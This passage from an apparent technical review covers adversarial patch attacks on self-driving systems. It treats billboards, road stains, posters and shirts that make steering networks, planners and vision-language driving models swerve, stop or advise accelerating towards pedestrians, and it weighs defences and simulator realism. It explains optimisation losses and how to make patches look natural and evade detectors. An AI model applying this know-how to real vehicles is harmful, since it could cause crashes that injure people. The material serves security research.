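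The test could easily have missed a larger loss of strength, though. The patches were 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long, and nearly every attack succeeds at that size, so the success rate has little room to rise. The time to success could still improve, but OpenPilot limits how fast the steering wheel can turn, so a stronger attack may not move the car any sooner. Stealth would probably weaken a smaller patch more. At the middle setting, the success rate fell from 100% for a 36-metre patch to 66% for a 12-metre one, but the team didn't report success rates for the other two settings at 12 metres. The comparison of settings also has no full-colour patch, so it shows the effect of making the stains fainter but not the effect of using stains at all.

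Search quality mattered much more than the stealth setting. When the team optimised for random views of a single frame and ignored how the car would move, the 36-metre patch succeeded in only 50% of cases. A straight white line did little better at 54%, even though the team tried every combination of end points. The line could be brighter than the stains, but it had only two adjustable numbers.

#### Would drivers notice?

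To test the disguise, Sato and colleagues showed 100 people with driving experience a series of still images from a driver's seat. The participants imagined the car was steering itself and said for each image whether they would take over. One series contained a clean patch in plain asphalt colour as a control.

At the two stealthier settings, fewer than 15% of people would have taken over driving 2.5 seconds before the attack succeeded, about the same as for the clean patch. Even with the most visible stains, the share was below 20% at that point and below 25% just before the patch took effect.

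The clean patch is a good control, but the question measures trust in the car as much as appearance. A driver may find a stain very odd and still expect the system to handle it. The team also accepted only people who would not have taken over on the bare road, which excluded the most cautious drivers. With 100 participants, a rate of 15% has a margin of about seven percentage points either way, so rates described as "about the same" could still differ modestly.

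#### Tests with printed patches

The team printed a road and a patch at a scale of 1:12 and placed OpenPilot's own camera in front of them. The software steered 24.5° to the left with the patch, against the 23.4° the program had predicted, and 0.9° to the right without it. With the patch, the angle stayed between 20° and 24° to the left under 12 lighting conditions, from dusk to an overcast noon. The patch lost much less strength in printing than Zhou and colleagues' billboard did, perhaps because grey tones are easier to reproduce than colours. However, the camera stood still, and the paper road had no traffic, shadows or wear.

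In LGSVL, a driving simulator, a patch 70 metres long made the car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck in every run from 18 starting positions. In a final test with a real Toyota, the team put no patch on the road and instead fed the false lane positions directly into the software. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs, but the test doesn't show whether a natural-looking patch would cause those false positions on a real road.

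### Posters from a generator

*PhysGAN* is closer to the billboard attacks because it targets networks that steer directly from images. Kong and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The discriminator learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, while the generator learns to produce pictures that are harder to distinguish.

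Here the generator takes features that the steering network computes from a 20-frame video and turns them into a poster. The program pastes the poster into every frame and measures E, the difference between the steering predictions with the original sign and with the poster. The generator minimises

L = L_GAN + λ · β · exp( −E/β )

where L_GAN is lower when the discriminator mistakes the poster for the original, and λ and β are constants. The exponential makes the reward for more steering error fade. Once E reaches 3β, an extra degree of error counts for only 5% of what it did at the start, so the generator has more reason to improve the poster's appearance. NaturalADV's weighted sum has no such limit.

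A GAN normally learns from thousands of real pictures what such pictures have in common. This discriminator instead compares the poster with the sign it replaces, so it acts as a learned penalty for differing from that sign. The team used an Apple Watch advertisement and a McDonald's sign because the signs in the recordings were too blurred to judge the likeness.

The table shows the errors of a DAVE-2 network, adapted to take short videos, on seven recorded scenes. The values are the square roots of the mean squared errors that Kong and colleagues report.

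| Attack | Steering error |
|---|---|
| Original sign | 1.0° to 2.1° |
| Random noise on the sign | 1.3° to 2.4° |
| One gradient step on the sign, from the middle frame | 1.8° to 4.0° |
| PhysGAN poster | 8.2° to 12.2° |
| One gradient step on the whole image | 10.2° to 14.7° |

The original sign is a proper benign patch, which Zhou and colleagues' tests lacked, but the error values reported for it contain mistakes. They are identical for two different steering networks in five of the seven scenes. For DAVE-2, the mean squared error is also larger than the square of the largest single error in four scenes, which is impossible if both cover the same frames. The gap between the sign and the poster is wide enough that PhysGAN probably had a large effect, but the sign's exact values are unreliable.

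The printed posters had a smaller effect. The steering error averaged 4.8° for the McDonald's poster and 7.2° for the Apple poster. Kong and colleagues' summary gives an average of up to 19.17°, but their frame-by-frame results show that this is the error in the last frame before the car passed the McDonald's poster. Most of the error came late, when it had little time to move the car sideways. Between the first ten frames and the last ten, the average rose from 1.3° to 8.3° for the McDonald's poster and from 3.2° to 11.2° for the Apple poster.

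In a rough closed-loop test, a person drove at 5 miles an hour and steered by hand according to the network's errors. With the adversarial sign, the car strayed up to 1.5 metres and reached the kerb after ten seconds. It strayed 0.47 metres with the original sign.

Kong and colleagues call the posters visually indistinguishable from the originals, but they support this only with pictures, not with human ratings or similarity scores. They also did not run the generator without the discriminator, which would have measured how much the natural look weakened the attack. The rival patches they tested came from a single frame or scene, so PhysGAN may have beaten them because it used whole videos.

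Zhou and colleagues' unrestricted patterns allow a crude comparison with PhysGAN. They shifted the steering of one DAVE-2 version by more than 10° on average in six of seven similar scenes. PhysGAN's steering error exceeded 10° in four, on a measure that is always at least as large as the average. A natural look may therefore have weakened the attack moderately, although the networks, signs and frames all differed.

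### Searching among natural pictures

A penalty towards a target image pulls every colour back towards one picture. The alternative is to search only among pictures that an image generator can produce. If G is a generator trained on photographs and z the list of numbers it turns into a picture, the program looks for

z* = argmax S( G(z) )

and never edits a pixel directly. A small change in z may turn a dog's head or recolour its fur, whereas a small change in pixels usually adds speckle. The result depends on how much of the set of natural pictures the generator covers. The program can also still drive z to unusual values at which the picture falls apart, so most methods limit how far z can move.

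Researchers have developed these methods mainly to hide people from object detectors. *Diffusion to Confusion* compares three kinds of patch on YOLOv2, a fast detector. The score is mean average precision, scaled so that the detector gets 100 without a patch, and a lower score means a stronger attack. The middle column gives the score when a defence finds patches and removes them from the image. The last column gives the share of votes that called each method's patches natural in a survey of 114 people.

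| Patch | Score | Score with defence | Votes for "natural" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 2.68 | 24.53 | 2.6% |
| From a GAN | 12.06 | 16.32 | 14.0% |
| From a diffusion model | 11.62 | 11.62 | 69.3% |

An unoptimised generated picture scored 62.74. Measured from that baseline, the diffusion patch kept about 85% of the unrestricted patch's effect. It was also slightly stronger and far more natural than the GAN patch, so the older GAN method was well short of the best possible trade-off between strength and naturalness.

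With the defence, the diffusion patch is stronger than the unrestricted one. This is consistent with the subset argument, because the search for the unrestricted patch ignored the defence. A search that included it could find an unrestricted patch at least as strong as the diffusion patch. But in practice a patch has to work against whatever defence is present, and a natural look may then be an advantage.

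The same study has a small example of a restriction that did not noticeably weaken the patch. Against another detector, a patch that the program kept close to the prompt "dog" scored 8.45 (lower is stronger). Without the prompt during the search, the patch lost its natural look and scored 8.21, only slightly better. A patch with the prompt "car" scored 7.75, better than both. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they don't suggest that a natural look greatly weakens the patch.

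Larger patches also worked better in *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025), which uses GAN patches against image classifiers. The success rate rose from 19% for patches of 8×8 pixels to 98% for 32×32. The realistic patches also kept a high success rate, but as with the long road patches, any strength lost by looking natural is hard to detect when the patch is large.

#### Letting the subject change

*Diff-NAT* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) sorts earlier natural patches into three families. Some start from noise and impose a fixed style, such as a cartoon. Others stay close to a chosen picture, and the rest use a generator with a fixed subject. The paper finds a "pervasive imbalance" in all three families, with each restriction narrowing the search and weakening the attack.

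Diff-NAT addresses this by letting the subject of the picture change. It starts with the prompt "A high quality image of a dog" and represents the word "dog" as a list of numbers it can adjust. It alternates between adjusting these numbers, which may turn the dog into a bird, and adjusting the noise from which the diffusion model makes the picture. In terms of the subset argument, the set N now contains many kinds of natural picture, including dogs, so its strongest member is at least as strong as the strongest dog.

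The choice of subject greatly affected the attack's strength. With fixed prompts and otherwise identical settings, the YOLOv3 detector's score, where lower means a stronger attack, was 24.24 for a dog, 25.35 for an astronaut on a horse, 53.88 for a cat on a windowsill and 60.11 for a field of sunflowers. Someone who tried only sunflowers would conclude that a natural look ruins the attack. NaturalADV's table may have the same weakness, because it uses a single target picture.

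On YOLOv2, Diff-NAT lowered the score to 4.37, compared with 9.70 for the best earlier natural patch tested. Yan and colleagues didn't include an unrestricted patch in their main results, so these scores show only an improvement over other natural patches. *Diffusion to Confusion* reports a score of 2.68 for an unrestricted patch, and the two papers' YOLOv2 scores for the methods they share agree to within a point. By that comparison, Diff-NAT would be less than two points weaker than the unrestricted patch, whereas the earlier diffusion patch was about nine points weaker.

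The agreement doesn't hold for every detector. For YOLOv4-tiny, Yan and colleagues list the earlier diffusion method at 23.15, but its own paper reports 8.45, which would beat Diff-NAT's 9.64. Diff-NAT's lead there may come from differences in how the two teams ran the test.

The evidence on appearance is weaker. Forty-five people each picked the four most natural patches out of 16, so each patch would get about 25% if they chose at random. A Diff-NAT patch was the most popular, picked by 76%, but it was made for YOLOv3 and is not the one that scored 4.37. The options also included no real picture for comparison.

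#### Starting from a chosen picture

A company that wants to test a particular advertisement needs the patch to keep the same subject. *DiffPatch* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a reference picture and finds a partly noisy version that a diffusion model would turn back into that picture. It then alters this version within a fixed limit and has the model remove the noise.

The table shows how often the patches hid people from YOLOv4-tiny.

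| Patch | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reference picture, unaltered | 36.9% |
| T-SEA, unrestricted | 56.8% |
| AdvYOLO, unrestricted, made for YOLOv2 | 69.0% |
| *Diffusion to Confusion* | 75.0% |
| GAN | 78.9% |
| DiffPatch | 79.1% |

The table is only weak evidence that a restriction can increase strength. The natural patches appear stronger than the unrestricted ones, but the AdvYOLO patch was optimised for a different detector, and T-SEA is designed to work on detectors it was not optimised for. On the newer YOLOv10s, T-SEA succeeded in 61.1% of cases and this DiffPatch patch in 27.8%. The table is better evidence for including a benign patch for comparison, since the unaltered picture accounts for almost half of DiffPatch's success rate.

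Wang and colleagues' results still show a trade-off. A second round of optimisation raised the success rate on YOLOv4-tiny from 75.5% to 79.1%, but reduced the similarity between the patch and a description of the reference picture from 77.6% to 69.4%. A program computed this similarity, and the study has no human ratings to show whether people would notice the change.

### From detectors to steering

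Diff-NAT and DiffPatch attack object detectors, and neither paper tests a steering network. Their small losses in attack strength may not carry over to steering. A billboard has to keep working as the car moves, and it is further from what the steering network needs to find than a patch on a shirt is from the person a detector needs to find.

Natural steering patches could benefit from people having much sharper eyesight than von Stein and colleagues' camera, which blurs the fine detail on a billboard 28 metres away. A picture could contain lettering and faces that drivers recognise, while its average colours match those of a strong coarse patch. At that distance, the network would receive almost the same image from both.

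A strong patch can gain realistic detail without changing its average colours only if those colours are moderate. An area can average pure red only if every point in it is pure red, which leaves no room for detail. A developer could measure how much strength a natural look takes away by capping the brightness and saturation of a coarse patch, then adding realistic detail without changing the average colours, and counting crashes after each step.

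## Do patches work against newer driving agents, and can they be detected?

A DAVE-2 network controls the steering directly, so a patch that changes its prediction also changes the steering. Newer driving agents, the complete programs that drive the car, add other sensors, controllers and safety rules, any of which can weaken the attack. In CARLA tests, patches made three such agents stop. The researchers report steering results for two agents, and the patches steered neither out of its lane.

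### Between the camera and the wheels

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* lists nine agents with public code from the CARLA leaderboard, published between 2019 and 2023. Six of them predict waypoints, a short list of positions that the car should pass through next. Three also use lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. All nine use camera images, so a patch can still appear in their input.

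Extra cameras help only if the network gives their images enough weight. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked one of three cameras at a time by faintly changing its whole image. Attacking the front camera lowered the driving scores of four systems by 47% to 74%, although the other two views were clean. Attacking a side camera lowered the scores by 7% to 51%.

Lidar should be hard to fool with a printed picture, because a flat board has the same shape whatever its colours. But that helps only if the agent relies on the lidar when the camera is wrong. Sahu and colleagues blurred every camera frame for Transfuser and Interfuser, which both use lidar, and left the lidar untouched. Transfuser's driving score fell from 100 to 0.13, and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. Blur affects far more of the image than a patch does, so this shows only that working lidar does not always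 protect an agent from bad camera images.

If the network predicts waypoints, a controller has to turn them into steering. The usual type is a PID controller, which in one common form computes

s = K₁·e + K₂·ē + K₃·Δe

where e is the aim angle (the direction of the waypoints relative to the car's heading), ē its recent average, Δe its latest change and the K values are constants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that K₁ is 1, K₂ is 0.5 and K₃ is 0, and that the average covers 20 frames. In a right-hand bend with a steady aim angle of 0.4, the steering is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. If a patch lowers the aim angle to 0.3 for five frames, the average falls only to 0.375 and the steering to 0.49. The patch has reduced the aim angle by 25% but the steering by 19%. After 20 frames the reduction would reach the full 25%, so this kind of controller mainly weakens short attacks.

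Some agents also check the waypoints against the planned route. NEAT and TCP, which use cameras without lidar, receive the route as a series of GPS positions. If the waypoints point too far away from the next position, the agent ignores them and steers towards that position. A patch can't move a GPS position, so pushing the waypoints past this limit doesn't help the attack.

### Three unmodified agents in CARLA

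*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* tested patches on NEAT, TCP and Rails without changing the agents' code. Rails is an older design that predicts steering, throttle and brake directly and receives no GPS positions. In the paper's threat model, the attacker has the network weights but does not know the controllers and rules. The patches were computed from images recorded while each agent drove several times past two places in one of CARLA's towns, a straight road and a right turn.

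The loss depends on the goal and on what the network predicts. To stop an agent that outputs commands, the program minimises 1 − b, where b is the braking, from 0 to 1. To stop an agent that outputs waypoints (xᵢ, yᵢ), it minimises

Σ ( xᵢ² + yᵢ² )

The car is at (0, 0), so this pulls all the waypoints back to where the car already is. For steering, the loss in simplified form is

0.1 · (v − v*)² + 50 · (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − s*)²

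where v is the speed implied by the waypoints, aᵢ the direction to waypoint i, and v* and s* are the attacker's targets. The search also penalises unprintable colours and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels.

The stopping patches were coarse, at 12 or 16 pixels on a side, and apparently measured four metres by four. All three agents stopped on the straight road and failed to complete the route. In control runs with TCP, the car drove on normally with no patch, with a patch of random noise, and with a patch optimised without allowing for CARLA's lighting and the camera's blur. It stopped only for the fully optimised patch, in all three repetitions. So the optimisation caused the stop, although an ordinary picture would have been a useful further control. Daylight in the simulator had bleached the patch's colours, so the team switched off lighting effects on it, which made the attack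 easier.

The steering patches were larger, and each attack used two of them. On the straight road they were meant to send the car left into the opposite lane, and at the turn to make it drive straight on. Both agents in the table below drove normally past them, although the patches changed what the networks predicted. The team then switched off the GPS rules and also tried replacing the network's aim angle with a constant one:

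| Test | TCP | NEAT |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, rules on | stays in lane | stays in lane |
| Constant wrong aim angle, rules on | stays in lane | stays in lane |
| Patch, rules off | leaves lane | still turns right |
| Constant wrong aim angle, rules off | leaves lane | leaves lane |

The second row shows that the rules would have kept the car in its lane at these places even if an attacker had complete control of the aim angle. The team calculates that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the town. Attacks might also fail in the other 70%.

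NEAT's result is harder to explain, because the patch failed even without the rules. The team thinks the PID controller was probably responsible, but the same controller passed on a constant wrong angle, so it doesn't block all wrong steering. More likely, the patch changed the aim angle too little or too briefly. It only weakened the predicted right turn, and the controller may have smoothed out much of that effect.

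Making the car stop probably works better because the GPS rule checks only the direction of the waypoints, and a car that stands still isn't heading the wrong way. An agent must also be ready to brake for anything that appears on the road, whereas it rarely needs to leave its route.

The study gives no steering result for Rails. Rails has no GPS positions to check its predictions against and no waypoints to smooth, so it is the most like DAVE-2 of the three agents. If patches steered Rails but not TCP off the road, that would be much better evidence that the rules and controllers protect an agent from patches.

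The study also didn't test the rules against an attacker who knew about them. Such an attacker could choose a target direction just within the limit. Suppose the rule tolerates deviations of 10°. A car travelling at 8 metres per second and heading 3° off course drifts about 1.3 metres in three seconds. If the next GPS position is then 30 metres away, it is only about 5° from the car's heading, so the rule would not be triggered. This example doesn't show that a patch can produce such a small, steady error. The study didn't test natural-looking patches either, because it assumed that nobody in the car was watching the road.

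### Planners that choose from a list of paths

Some newer driving systems plan a path using methods borrowed from image generators. Bouzidi and colleagues point out that the planners they tested still choose from a fixed list. DiffusionDrive refines 20 typical paths and picks one, while three versions of a planner called GTRS choose from lists of 4,096 to 16,384 paths. In each case, a network scores the candidates and the car follows the highest-scoring one without a further safety check.

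Because the planner picks the path with the highest score, a small change in the scores can make its output jump. Suppose a safe path scores 2.00 and a path into the car ahead scores 1.90. If a patch lowers the first score by 0.06 and raises the second by 0.06, the planner switches to the dangerous path. A similarly small disturbance to DAVE-2 would change the steering only slightly.

Choosing the highest score has no useful gradient, since a tiny change in the image normally leaves the choice as it is. During the search, the program therefore replaces the chosen path with a weighted average of all the paths τᵥ:

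τ̂ = Σ wᵥ · τᵥ, with wᵥ = exp(β·ℓᵥ) / Σⱼ exp(β·ℓⱼ)

where ℓᵥ is the score of path v. A large β gives almost all the weight to the best path. The tests use the planner's real choice.

Bouzidi and colleagues' loss, DERAIL, rewards plans that drive far ahead without swerving, move far to one side, or brake abruptly. These aims partly conflict. In a test on whole images, GTRS-Dense, the version with the longest list, had a collision rate of 48.7% under the full loss and 57.0% without the braking term.

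The tests used NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real traffic. A planner receives recorded camera images and plans a path, and a simulator moves the car along that path and checks for collisions. The planner gets no new images as the car moves, so the test isn't closed-loop.

The program pasted each patch onto the nearest vehicle, 5 to 10 metres ahead, at half the vehicle's apparent width and height. As a control, Bouzidi and colleagues used a patch of random colours. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the car was at fault for a collision, and the percentage in which the time to a possible collision fell below a safe limit.

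| Planner | Collisions: no patch | Random | Adversarial | Unsafe time: no patch | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3 | 2.2 | 13.6 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 22.8 |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3 | 9.2 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 9.3 | 10.9 |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.1 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 8.5 |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

DiffusionDrive's unsafe-time rate rose by 18 points. The random patch accounts for about 2 of those points, and the optimisation accounts for the rest. GTRS-Dense was much less affected in absolute terms, but its collision rate still quadrupled. The effect on GTRS-DP was small.

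Bouzidi and colleagues also report attack success rates of 51% to 69%, but these are much less informative because they count any fall in the driving score as a success. By that standard, random patches succeeded 42% to 55% of the time. The percentages match whole numbers out of 67 recorded drives, which would mean that on GTRS-Aug the adversarial patches succeeded in 34 drives and the random ones in 32.

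The paper calls the patches universal, but according to its appendix, the program trained a separate patch for each recorded drive and tested it on the same drive. As with Zhou and colleagues' billboards, the figures probably overstate a patch's effect on a new road. None of the patches had to look natural. An ordinary advertisement would have been a better control than random colours, since vans and buses often carry advertisements.

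Results from altering the whole image are a poor guide to how well a patch works. GTRS-DP was the most vulnerable of the four planners when the program could alter every pixel of the front camera's image, with collisions in 51% of scenes, but the patch hardly affected it. UniAda, a 2024 attack on end-to-end driving systems by Zhang, Keung and colleagues, uses DeepManeuver as a baseline but alters the whole image, so its results don't show how strong a patch on one surface could be.

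### Models that describe the road in words

Vision-language models answer questions about images in ordinary language, and some developers use them to drive. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, attacked three of these models in CARLA: Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. In one scenario, they used a one-square-metre patch on a bus shelter to try to make the model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian on a crossing. In the other, they used a two-square-metre billboard to try to make it recommend turning right, into a concrete barrier.

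The attack is black-box. At each step, the program generates 20 random noise patterns and tests the patch with each one added and then subtracted. It then adjusts the patch according to which changes brought the model's answer closer to a target sentence such as "The driver should turn right to exit the highway". Another network converts both sentences into vectors, and the angle between the vectors measures how close they are in meaning. The same loss can therefore apply to models that phrase their answers differently.

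| Model | Unsafe advice without attack | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 73.1% | 79.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 68.4% | 81.7% |

These are percentages of frames in which the model gave the unsafe advice, not crash rates, and the CARLA leaderboard study shows how much the two can differ. The study that reported these percentages describes no test with a random or ordinary picture on the same surface, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from the optimisation.

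The patches also changed the models' descriptions of the scene. Dolphins' descriptions mentioned the pedestrian in 92% of frames without the attack and 21% with it. For LeapVAD, the rate fell from 95% to 48%. LeapVAD's output recommended accelerating in 68% of the attacked frames, so in at least 16% of attacked frames it both mentioned the pedestrian and recommended accelerating. However, these mention rates come from a search for words such as "pedestrian", which would also count a statement that there are no pedestrians.

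Fernandez and colleagues conclude that temporal filtering, which acts only on advice that several frames agree on, would not help because the unsafe advice lasted for 6 to 8 consecutive frames. They didn't test such a filter, and their highway figures are inconsistent. The frames were half a second apart, and the attack apparently worked only between 5 and 30 metres away. At the stated 85 km/h, the car covers those 25 metres in about a second, enough time for only two or three frames. Either the car was slower or the attack worked from further away than the paper states.

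### A flower on two shirts

A patch that moves with the car can stay in view longer. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) printed patches on the shirts of simulated pedestrians to make a car stop for a stop sign that wasn't there. They attacked SimLingo, an agent that uses a language model to interpret camera images. They chose it because it was the only one of the 27 agents they examined that stopped properly at real stop signs.

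This is one of the few attacks on a driving agent with a restriction on appearance. The patch had to resemble a red camellia. The program minimised

L + k · ‖ patch − flower ‖

where L is small when a network detects a stop sign at the patch, and k sets the weight on resemblance. The team computed the patch on YOLOv5, a public object detector, and not on SimLingo itself. It had tried other pictures, including a mountain scene, but they worked less well than the flower, which already has roughly the colour and shape of a stop sign.

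The patch made SimLingo stop when placed over the picture on a real signpost, but a single shirt was too small for it. The team therefore split the pattern between two pedestrians, one slightly behind the other, so the halves lined up from the camera's position. The pedestrians stood still in some tests and walked along the pavement at about the car's speed in others. Each cell gives the number of runs out of ten in which the car stopped for a supposed stop sign.

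| Shirts | One pedestrian | Two, standing | Two, walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flower | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Flower with adversarial pattern | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The movement mattered, since five stops in ten against none would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.03 by Fisher's exact test). The evidence that the adversarial pattern helped is much weaker. The difference between five stops and three could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.65), so the plain flower may have worked just as well. SimLingo's descriptions don't support the pattern either. With two walking pedestrians, SimLingo reported about 26 stop signs for every pedestrian when they wore the plain flower, and 14 when they wore the optimised one.

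On YOLOv5, the pattern made a large difference, producing false stop signs in 33% of images compared with 0.7% for the plain flower. Little of that advantage seems to have carried over to SimLingo, but the ordinary picture's resemblance to a stop sign did. An unmodified photograph of a flower made the car stop in three runs out of ten, which is an interesting result for naturalness. Without that control, Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues could easily have credited all five stops to the optimisation.

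### Detecting an attack

Sahu and colleagues built a detector, also called AD², that runs beside the driving agent and needs no access to the agent's internal calculations. It receives images from three cameras at two successive moments, and a small network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One part compares the three overlapping views, and another compares the two moments. The idea is that an attack often makes the views disagree or the scene change too abruptly. The detector labels the input as normal, blur, electromagnetic interference, or false objects that a program has added to the image.

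The team trained the detector on 11,210 examples from one CARLA route and tested it on 4,450 from another. The detector labelled every test example correctly. CyberDet, an older detector with about 20 times as many parameters, reached 98.1% accuracy.

None of the 1,780 normal examples set off a false alarm, but if the examples are independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.17%. At 20 images per second, that would mean a false alarm about every 30 seconds. CyberDet wrongly flagged 2.5% of the normal examples, which would be one every two seconds. A much longer test is needed to show that a detector raises few enough false alarms for ordinary driving. It should include rain and dirty lenses, which can also make the cameras disagree.

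The detector also had examples of all three attacks in its training data. Two methods trained only on normal images recognised the blur, but they labelled nearly every normal image as an attack. A perfect score on known attacks is therefore little evidence that a detector would catch new ones.

AD² would probably not detect a patch on a billboard. The patch is part of the scene, so overlapping cameras record the same pattern and it moves smoothly from one frame to the next, leaving no inconsistency to detect. A patch detector would have to recognise the pattern itself, which is harder if the pattern looks like an advertisement. In *Diffusion to Confusion*, a defence that removes patches had no effect on the natural-looking diffusion patch.

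Sahu and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector, but acknowledge that stronger attacks on such detectors are possible. An attacker with the detector's weights could add its output to the loss and search for a pattern that misleads the agent without triggering the alarm. The researchers think this would be difficult with sound waves or electromagnetic signals, which would have to be very precise, but a printed pattern doesn't have that problem.

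Sahu and colleagues suggest that the car make a safe halt after the detector raises an alarm. But then someone who only wants to stop the car can do so by setting off the detector, without fooling the driving agent.

### Filtering images and retraining networks

A simpler defence alters every image before it reaches the network, to try to destroy the adversarial pattern. Bouzidi and colleagues tried changing the colours, smoothing the image and adding noise. For DiffusionDrive, smoothing reduced the loss of driving score from 58% to 33%. For GTRS-DP, none of the filters brought the loss below 65%, and for GTRS-Dense, adding noise slightly increased it. The attack did not account for the filters, so an attacker who included them in the search would probably cause larger losses. These tests used faint changes to the whole image, and smoothing would presumably help even less against a patch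 with large areas of one colour.

Bouzidi and colleagues instead recommend putting conventional software between the planner and the car to reject paths that lead off the road or into another vehicle, but they didn't test this. The GPS rules in TCP and NEAT are a simple version of the same idea, and the only defence discussed here that researchers have tested against steering patches.

Interfuser has a safety controller that restricts the agent's actions, and Sahu and colleagues credit it with making Interfuser more robust than Transfuser. The controller didn't prevent the collapse under continuous blur. The two agents also differ in other ways, so a fair test of the controller's effect would be to run Interfuser with it switched off.

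Adversarial training tries to make the network itself more robust. Mądry and colleagues describe it as a contest between two searches. For a steering network and a patch p, it reads

min over θ of E[ max over p of L( f(θ, x + p), y ) ]

The inner search looks for the patch that causes the largest steering error, and the outer one adjusts the weights θ to make even this error small. Each time the weights change, the old patches become less relevant and the program has to compute new ones. Computing 1,000 patches with DeepManeuver would take almost five days, at 405 seconds each. Patches from recorded images are much faster to compute, but the network would then train against weaker patches.

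In 2020, Pavlitskaya and colleagues studied whether patch attacks on end-to-end vehicle control are feasible and how to suppress them. Ordinary variation in the training images may not be enough to protect a planner. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that this kind of training made GTRS-Aug somewhat more robust, because its performance fell the least in their test on a single drive. Over all the drives, however, the patches raised its collision rate more than that of any other planner except DiffusionDrive.

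How natural the patches look also matters in adversarial training, because a network trained only against grids of coloured squares may learn to ignore such grids and still react to an optimised advertisement. To test this, developers could train one network on coloured grids and another on a mixture of grids and natural-looking patches. They could then compute new patches of both kinds against each trained network, with full access to its weights, and count how often the car leaves the road.

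## How far do simulator results carry over to a real car?

Nearly all the crash rates discussed so far come from simulators. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) distinguish two errors in simulated tests: false confidence, when a failure that happens on the real car doesn't appear in the simulator, and false alarms, when a failure happens only in the simulator. Of the 235 studies they examined on the gap between simulation and reality, only 61 measured it in more than one respect, such as both the camera images and the car's behaviour.

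### Pasting and re-rendering

Most of the billboard attacks paste the warped pattern into the finished camera image. The alternative, re-rendering, gives the billboard a new surface and has the simulator draw the whole scene again.

Pasting is fast, but the colours come out the same at noon and at dusk. A real camera records roughly

I = e · (p · E + s)

where p is the share of light that the surface reflects, E the light falling on it, s the glare and e the exposure. A shadow lowers E on part of the board. Glare adds the same amount to light and dark areas, which can wash out the pattern. If two areas would have brightness levels of 200 and 50, a glare of 100 raises them to 255 and 150, because the scale stops at 255. The difference between them shrinks from 150 to 105. A bright board may also make the camera lower its exposure, which darkens the road as well, whereas pasting never changes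 a pixel outside the board. And if a lamp post stands in front of the board, a pasted pattern covers it unless the program leaves those pixels out.

Re-rendering includes effects such as sun and shadow as far as the simulator models them. Von Stein and colleagues add that pasting works poorly on surfaces made of several planes, such as a car body. They still used pasting for their billboards, so their crash rates probably reflect little of how sun and shadow would affect a patch.

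Some researchers paste the patch onto images during the search and re-render it during the test. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* computed each patch on pasted images, with random colour changes and some blur to imitate the camera, then loaded the finished patch into CARLA as a surface. But the lighting effects were switched off, so the surface gave off fixed colours regardless of the light in the scene. A re-rendered patch can therefore lack the lighting effects that re-rendering is supposed to add.

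Weather and light can decide whether an attack works. JackZebra shows patches on a screen at the back of the vehicle in front. *Beyond Crash* tested it on one CARLA route in 14 combinations of weather and light, and the victim car followed the whole false route in 11 of them. Heavy rain blurred the patch in two of the failures. In the third, low sun reflected off the front vehicle and shifted the patch's colours.

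### Ink and screens

Zhou and colleagues' non-printability score multiplies together a colour's distances to all the printable colours, so its size depends heavily on the colour scale. If there are 30 printable colours and each is 0.5 away on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is about a billionth and will have almost no effect on the search. On a scale from 0 to 255, the same distances give a 64-digit number, which would far outweigh the steering error. The distance to the nearest printable colour would be easier to balance against the rest of the loss. With either measure, the list of printable colours is valid only for the light in which it was measured.

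The viewing angle also changes as the car approaches. A board that faces the traffic from five metres to the side appears 10° off-centre from 28 metres away and 45° from five metres. Perspective mapping reproduces the narrower shape, but not the sky reflected in glossy paper or the colour shift that many screens show from the side.

Sunlight reflecting off a screen lowers its contrast. If white areas have a brightness of 500 and black areas 1, a reflection that adds 200 to both cuts the contrast from 500:1 to about 3.5:1. Screens also redraw their image many times a second, and some dim by flickering too fast for people to see. A camera with a very short exposure can catch such a screen while it is partly dark or between two images. A patch with fixed colours in a simulator does not flicker.

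### A simulated copy of a real track

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a simulator with a real 1:16-scale Donkey Car on an 11-metre indoor track. They used a photograph of the track as the simulator's road surface and matched the simulated camera's field of view, height and frame rate to the real one's. They trained three steering networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, separately on the real and simulated tracks. Each of the six trained networks could drive 50 laps without leaving the road.

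The team then disturbed the camera images and drove one lap with each setting. Some disturbances were ordinary corruptions, such as blur, fog or changed brightness. The others came from an adversarial attack that, like Wu and colleagues' image-agnostic attack, adds the same perturbation to every image. The table shows the number of laps on which the car left the road, even briefly.

| Network | Corruptions, simulator | Corruptions, real car | Attack, simulator | Attack, real car |
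|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 57 of 95 | 66 of 95 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Chauffeur | 63 of 95 | 68 of 95 | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Epoch | 77 of 95 | 72 of 95 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

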